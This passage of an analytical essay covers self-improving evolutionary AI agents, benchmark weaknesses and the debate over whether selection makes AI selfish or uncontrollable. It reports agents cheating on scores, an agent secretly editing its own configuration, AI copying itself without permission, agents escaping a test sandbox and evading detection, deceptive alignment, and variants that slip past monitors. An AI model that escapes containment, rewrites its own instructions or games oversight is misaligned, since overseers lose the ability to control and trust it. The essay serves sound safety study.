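On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% of the full benchmark, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The next two tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test score over five runs:

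| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the improvement method fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format. The early gains therefore came partly from learning how to submit an answer. Random guessing in the right format would have scored about 0.5 if accepted and rejected papers were equally common. The fairest comparison is with the version that people had adapted to each task. The hyperagents matched it without that manual work, which is an achievement. Their medians were higher on both tasks, but the differences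 were not statistically significant.

In paper review, agents are scored on how well they agree with past decisions. The NeurIPS experiments showed that another committee would often have decided differently, so an agent could score well by learning a particular community's habits. The robot task tests general skill better because the final test differs from the task used during the search. Agents first designed rewards that taught the robot to walk forward, then had to design rewards that made it raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump, while those from the hand-adapted version often only made it stand tall.

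Some hyperagents also wrote themselves tools to track results across generations and a memory for lessons and plans. In one memory entry, a hyperagent noted that a recent version had accepted 94% of papers and needed stricter criteria. To test whether such methods worked elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these two tasks to the fourth, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, the improvement methods the hyperagents had already developed raised the score from 0 to 0.630, while the original method produced no gain in the median run. Moving only the part that modifies agents worked almost as well, with a score of 0.620.

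That is good evidence that the hyperagents had learned something transferable about improving agents. But the starting score was again zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from just fixing the format.

The hyperagents still didn't control everything that affected their improvement. Zhang and colleagues set the language models, the tasks and the scoring, and kept them fixed. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents, except in preliminary experiments where they let the system change it.

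### Search without a score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) leaves evaluation out of the search. It starts with an agent adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each generation, an agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of two earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, the actions and what went wrong. It looks for a limitation, changes the code and checks that the change works. Its successor then does the same.

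Two lineages of agents run in parallel and read each other's records. Agents in the capability lineage are told to build reusable tools that overcome a limitation, and agents in the adaptive lineage are told to get better at changing their approach when something fails. No agent sees a benchmark task or a score. After ten generations, the researchers test the last agent in each lineage.

A successor only has to run to replace its predecessor, so this is no longer evolutionary search in the usual sense. The direction comes from the instructions and from the language model's judgement of what would be an improvement. Yang and colleagues refined the instructions over several pilot runs by reading what the agents had done, and gave one of the two models additional design advice. So people did some selecting, but of the instructions' wording rather than of the agents.

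For comparison, the researchers ran two searches that did use scores. Linear search always revised the latest agent, and archive search could return to earlier ones. Both tested each candidate on ten SWE-bench tasks and kept the best. The table gives success rates on other tasks, using either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or DeepSeek's V4 models:

| Method | Verified: GPT | Verified: DeepSeek | Multilingual: GPT | Multilingual: DeepSeek | Search cost: GPT | Search cost: DeepSeek |
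|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 76.4% | 81.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% | – | – |
| Linear search | 77.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 73.3% | $12.35 | $8.59 |
| Archive search | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.7% | 70.0% | $7.53 | $7.90 |
| SelfSearch, capability | 78.2% | 87.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | $6.52 for both | $4.03 for both |
| SelfSearch, adaptive | 75.5% | 87.3% | 58.3% | 73.3% | as above | as above |

SelfSearch did about as well as the scored searches and cost less. On a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the capability agent raised the success rate from 43.8% to 55.1% with the GPT models and from 65.2% to 73.0% with DeepSeek's. The two lineages' average result was better than the first agent's in all six combinations of models and benchmark.

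Many of the differences are tiny, however. SelfSearch's lead over archive search on Verified with DeepSeek is one task out of 110, and its capability agent solved one task fewer than the first agent on Multilingual. The researchers ran only one full search for each set of models, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs. The scored searches also had a poor criterion, because with only ten tasks, one lucky success raises a candidate's score by ten percentage points. The comparison shows that a score this coarse added little, but it is much weaker evidence about a search with hundreds of test tasks.

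Yang and colleagues also tested what made SelfSearch work. When agents couldn't read earlier records, or when the first agent did all the editing, the average score on Verified fell by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, about two to four tasks out of 120. The agents' changes provide more direct evidence that editing experience can help. One agent built a text-search tool because it had trouble reading long records, and later used it to find related code while repairing a real project. Another tool, for reading records of past sessions, was useful for self-modification but never for the benchmark tasks, so a search that rewarded only benchmark scores would not have directly favored keeping it.

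The Darwin Gödel Machine did badly when every agent had to build on the latest one, yet SelfSearch worked that way throughout. The most likely explanation is that the models of 2026 make fewer harmful edits than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so selection has fewer to remove. If so, evaluation during the search may matter less for simple improvements to a coding agent, though it would still matter for changes whose value the model can't judge itself.

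### What the benchmarks miss

A search that uses a benchmark inherits the benchmark's faults. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found problems with both SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used as a fitness function, and the harder SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training.

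That is about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, gives a reported score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same benchmark. A model with that score fails only 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the faulty ones. It can do this by writing the particular solution the tests expect, which is easier if it has seen that solution before. At this level, selecting for a higher score could favour memory of the benchmark over programming skill.

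The same model's developer reports a score of 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, but *Vibe Coding* notes that the highest result from independent runs was roughly 59 to 61%, although those runs didn't include the newest models. This problem affects an evolutionary search less, because the search normally tests all its candidates under the same conditions.

Some benchmarks give different results under nearly identical conditions. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines three that reward agents for making software faster. The researchers reran the official solutions three times on each of four cloud machines. Only 11 of 140 tasks in one benchmark still gave a valid result every time, compared with 39 of 102 and 411 of 498 in the other two. If the official solution sometimes fails to count as faster, a search may keep an agent because of a lucky test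 run.

Cheating also makes fitness harder to measure. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated. An evolutionary search would also need a rule for scoring candidates that cheat, and if the rule counted cheating as success, the search would select for it.

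A sound benchmark can still be too narrow. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that the gains of models trained specifically for SWE-bench were largely confined to that benchmark, and some models became much worse at other programming tasks. The gains of the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines did carry over to new benchmarks, but they came from a different kind of change. Training alters a model's weights and can damage other skills, whereas a better tool for editing files is useful in almost any programming task. The same paper found that stronger models tend to do better on most tasks, so a benchmark can correctly rank systems of very different ability and still be a poor guide to small improvements.

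Evolutionary search depends on small improvements, and short tests measure them badly. If an agent would solve half of all similar tasks, its score on a random sample of n tasks has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. That is about 16 points for 10 tasks, 6.5 for 60 and 3.5 for 200. Comparing candidates on the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat, but the best of 80 candidates has probably still benefited from luck. This may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks that guided the search.

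A single total also doesn't show which tasks an agent can solve. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that an evolved population had collectively solved nine more of 60 tasks than its best member. Some of that gap could be chance, since if 20 agents each had a 10% chance of solving a task, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them solved it. But the differences between agents were also useful when Yan and colleagues had a language model compare how all the agents had handled the same task and suggest changes. Their best agents solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% of Polyglot, which was 3.2 and 5.9 percentage points more than the best agents from an otherwise similar method that compared only the chosen parents.

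An agent that scores 96.7% on Polyglot fails only seven or eight of the benchmark's 225 tasks. Even if all its tests are correct, Polyglot can now hardly distinguish between the best agents, though in 2025 it could separate weak agents from slightly better ones.

### Does the improvement build on itself?

These experiments show that an AI system can improve its own harness, and that some of the changes work with other models and tasks. For self-improvement to last, each improvement would also have to make further ones easier, so that later generations gained more from the same effort.

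The closest test so far is the hyperagents' move to mathematics grading. After 200 rounds in which they could keep modifying their improvement methods, hyperagents from earlier tasks reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but the experiment didn't show that it led to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

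Much of the progress also came from starting with very simple systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch began with similar basic agents, and both developed tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing an exact piece of text, which human engineers had already built for coding agents. When hyperagents started from a grading program that people had designed well, they improved its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

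Better underlying models have raised scores more than search has. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine took its agent from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. SelfSearch's first agent, a modified version of the same basic design, solved about 82% with DeepSeek V4 Flash before any search. The two sets of tasks were not identical and the designs differed slightly, but most of the difference probably comes from the model. None of these systems trained its own model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could also rewrite its training code, but the search would then have to complete a training run before it could test a candidate.

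## What else is selected along with intelligence?

An agent that reproduces because of its coding score passes on its whole program, including traits that no benchmark measures. Selection for one trait can therefore change others. In an evolving AI system, the most important of these are what the system tries to achieve and how reliably people can correct it or switch it off.

### Breeders and ecosystems

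In an April 2026 paper in PNAS, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels ask what would follow if AI systems underwent Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criterion and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody does either, and the systems that are best at copying themselves spread. Tierra, with its parasites, is one of their examples of an ecosystem.

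They argue that selection in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that harm doesn't require high intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

A breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem if some systems escape, and imperfect control favours those that can escape. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Suppose a filter deletes 99% of ordinary unauthorised copies of a program but only 50% of the copies of a variant that starts as 1 copy in 1,000. In each round, the variant becomes 50 times as common relative to the ordinary copies. If the survivors refill the population after each round, the variant's share is 5% after one round,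 71% after two and 99% after three, and the filter then stops only about half of all copies. This is why Müller and colleagues want human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

To evolve, things that copy themselves must also vary and pass on their differences. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses reproduce without mutating. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but think it could lead to an ecosystem.

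### When ability and control are linked

Farmers have bred plants and animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. Müller and colleagues explain that traits such as the taste of milk don't affect a farmer's ability to decide which animals breed. Intelligence is different, because people control other species largely by being cleverer. Breeding AI systems for intelligence reduces that advantage.

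An invented model shows what this argument depends on. Give each candidate two heritable traits, ability and controllability, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the top fifth become parents. If the breeder selects on ability alone, ability rises by 1.40 per generation and controllability changes by 1.40 × r, where r is the correlation between the two traits. If r is zero, control stays as it was. If r is −0.2, the breeder can choose among these policies:

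| What the breeder selects on | Change in ability per generation | Change in controllability per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | +1.40 | −0.28 |
| Ability, plus 0.2 × controllability | +1.37 | 0 |
| Both equally | +0.89 | +0.89 |

Ten generations of selection on ability alone would lower controllability by 2.8 standard deviations. Preventing this decline would reduce the gain in ability by only 2%, but the reduction grows as the two traits become more strongly linked, reaching 40% at a correlation of −0.8. The danger therefore depends on how closely the traits are linked and on whether the breeder can measure controllability at all.

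The evidence about the link is thin. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess computers far surpass human players and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, so greater skill gives it no new way to resist anyone. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) mentions two cases from animal breeding that point in opposite directions. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, whereas an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", so breeders can lose control even when they aren't selecting for intelligence.

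Measurement is the harder problem. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that as AI systems become more complex, breeders will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 tasks. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. However, an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a dog can't do.

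Boudry and Friederich find the argument that an evolved agent might hide its selfishness close to circular, since an agent would do so only if it were already selfish. They also say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect such a trait to build up over generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. But a mutation could by chance make a program behave well only under test conditions, even if the program had no motive to deceive. A breeder who saw only the tests would score that program as highly as one that always behaved well.

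### Does selection make AI selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour AI systems over people. As Boudry and Friederich present it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones.
2. Whatever meets these three conditions evolves by natural selection.
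3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. Advanced AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and will compete with people for power and resources.

The conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet them, but disagree with Hendrycks's third premise. They argue that selection produces selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no one with foresight chooses who reproduces. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting behaviour.

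Their argument is stronger. The first two premises can't support a conclusion about selfishness, because they are equally true of spaniels and wolves. But Hendrycks also argues that competition leads companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective agents, even if those agents are deceptive and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation. Airlines competed for passengers who wanted to fly safely, and flying became much safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it can fail in many more ways and its designers don't fully understand how it works. The comparison also depends on customers seeing the failures. Plane crashes are public, but customers choosing between AI products may not be able to see that the products are gradually becoming harder to control.

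### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Its developer may have selected for docility, but later users can select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of breeders, who bred them in many different directions, and that this variety makes a single selfish type less likely.

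This answer works for traits that spread only when people choose them, but not for a trait that lets a program spread by itself. If 999 breeders produce docile systems and one produces a system that copies itself without permission, its copies can still outnumber the docile systems.

Boudry and Friederich agree that such a "feral" AI would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He also mentions humans as an exception, since they drove several large species to extinction. This exception may be more relevant to AI because the humans' advantage was intelligence.

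In this debate, "domesticated" means only that people control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, because an army could breed them for lethality. Their argument is a reason to think that selfishness is less likely to evolve by accident under human selection, but it doesn't rule out other routes to dangerous AI.

### The right criterion and the wrong aim

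Even a breeder who selects for exactly the right behaviour may get a system that pursues something else. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it gave people desires for food and sex rather than a desire to have as many descendants as possible. With birth control and plentiful food, people can satisfy those desires without reproducing, or in ways that damage their health.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective (what the experimenter wants), the explicit incentives (what the search rewards), and the agent incentives (what a learning agent comes to pursue). With a wrong proxy, the search rewards something other than what the experimenter wants. Even with a perfect proxy, the agent may come to pursue something other than what the search rewards.

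For example, suppose a search selects robots by how often they find food, and a lamp always hangs above the food. One robot seeks food and another seeks lamps. Both succeed in 20 mazes out of 20, so selection favors neither. If someone moves the lamp away from the food in half of the mazes, the food-seeking robot still succeeds in all 20 and the lamp-seeking one in only 10. Varying the lamp's position during the search would have exposed the difference, but the experimenter would first have had to suspect that some robots were seeking the lamp.

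Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The base optimizer is the process that produces an agent. An agent that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may match the base optimizer's only under training conditions. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match. In deceptive alignment, the worst case they describe, the agent understands that it is in training and behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change its objective.

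Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit in the gap between what evolution rewarded and what humans came to want. A society that devoted everything to reproduction would largely lose love, justice and intellectual curiosity, so much of what people value exists because of that gap. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest it may be desirable for evolved agents to move beyond their incentives. But people judge the human outcome by values that came out of the same process, so it gives no assurance that an evolved machine's aims would suit anyone else.

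### Is evolution a good guide to training?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Evolution selected genomes, which specify how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding. Each person then learned their particular aims, and natural selection couldn't correct those aims as they formed. But gradient descent adjusts the network itself throughout training. The fact that people want things other than reproduction is therefore weak evidence about the aims of a trained network.

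*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI models to dogs rather than wild animals. The reason is that developers choose the text a model learns from and the situations in which they reward it, as breeders control an animal's surroundings.

Pope's objection is persuasive for a network that gradient descent trains directly, but much weaker for systems in which evolution designs the learner. On the nutrient trail in Avida, selection acted on inherited programs, and each organism then learned what its own cues meant. Clune's plan for an AI-generating algorithm has the same two levels. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls in between, because selection changes the instructions and tools around a language model whose aims, if it has any, come mostly from gradient training.

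Instructions can still change what a system does. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, describes a reported case involving the AI agent program OpenClaw. An agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

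Boudry doubts that current AI systems have the kind of aims that evolved creatures have. He argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to their own survival, whereas an AI system has narrow targets and does nothing until someone gives it a task. A reader of his essay replied by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader took the agents' efforts to evade detection as a sign of self-preservation. But METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. If so, Boudry is right that a drive to survive doesn't automatically come with ability, but systems can still do serious harm in pursuit of a score.

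### Control and creativity

An open-ended search is useful because it finds things its designers didn't expect, but this also makes its products hard to control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies developing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including discoveries that could help someone build weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists share, which would probably slow progress greatly. Nobody knows which arrangement between these extremes would best balance benefit and risk.

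Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety always makes the third worse. They illustrate this with OpenClaw, whose registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that safety work fell behind in one fast-growing project, but doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. In the breeding model above, safety required little loss of ability because ability and control were only weakly linked.

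### What the safeguards would cost

Control over copying is the safeguard with the widest support. Müller and colleagues propose that people approve all reproduction and treat variants of a model as genetic material. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such control would require little change to a search such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a central program already decides which agents reproduce.

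Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators first need to know when a system has become evolvable. They suggest checking for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory or code persist.
- Something produces variation.
- Something selects among the variants.
- The system has access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computers.

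They would also require developers to record each variant's ancestry, as many evolutionary searches already do. Their letter presents no trial of the scheme.

Sheth and colleagues propose technical safeguards for the search itself, as directions for research rather than finished methods. They report no tests of them on open-ended systems. The costs below are inferences from how each safeguard works, and the last column gives the nearest related evidence:

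| Safeguard | Cost to the search | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People filter what the search produces | Human time for every decision | People sped up the search for robots that could solve mazes; that study did not measure safety |
| Cheap monitors pass doubtful cases to better ones | Extra computation; false alarms remove useful stepping stones | Oversight of much stronger models usually failed in three of four games, and about half the time in debate |
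| Agents give readable reasons for their decisions | Extra computation; may exclude designs nobody can interpret | Current methods often suit particular kinds of network, so they may not fit newly evolved ones |
| Overseers evolve alongside the agents | A second search, which can go round in circles | Coevolution has produced harder mazes and test cases, without a safety aim |
| The search stays close to behaviour known to be safe | Loss of stepping stones outside the safe region | Similar methods exist for reinforcement learning |
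| A budget limits complexity or the size of each change | More generations to get equally far | None reported |
| Fixed rules forbid certain behaviour | Loss of anything the rules forbid, harmful or not | Some work suggests that language models can judge whether an action follows a policy |
| Alignment training continues as the agents change | Repeated retraining and fresh human feedback | Existing methods mainly suit bounded tasks |
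| Safety tests and deliberate attacks continue throughout | Testing of every generation | Evolutionary search has found prompts that make language models misbehave |
| Agents run in an isolated environment | No learning from the outside world | OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026 |

Human review quickly becomes impractical. FunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. Checking each program for one minute would take one person about eight working years. If a monitor flagged only 1% of the programs for review, the same person would need about four weeks. But if one program in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor caught 99% of those, it would still miss ten. Any of these could become a parent, and selection would then favour the traits that got it past the monitor.

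Allowing only safe behaviour can also stop the search from reaching a good result that is itself permitted, just as a pass mark of 1 cut off the best string in the four-bit trap function. Larger mutations could jump over the forbidden region, but a limit on the size of each change would rule them out.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how many extra evaluations a search needs when it must avoid undesirable kinds of solution. They would give a MAP-Elites search a list of desirable cells in its grid and a list of undesirable ones. The search would have to find excellent solutions for the desirable cells without ever discovering good ones for the undesirable cells, and would then be compared with an unrestricted search. They also describe a simpler version for novelty search, in which robots must find as many new behaviours as possible and the search must never try one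 that crashes into a wall.
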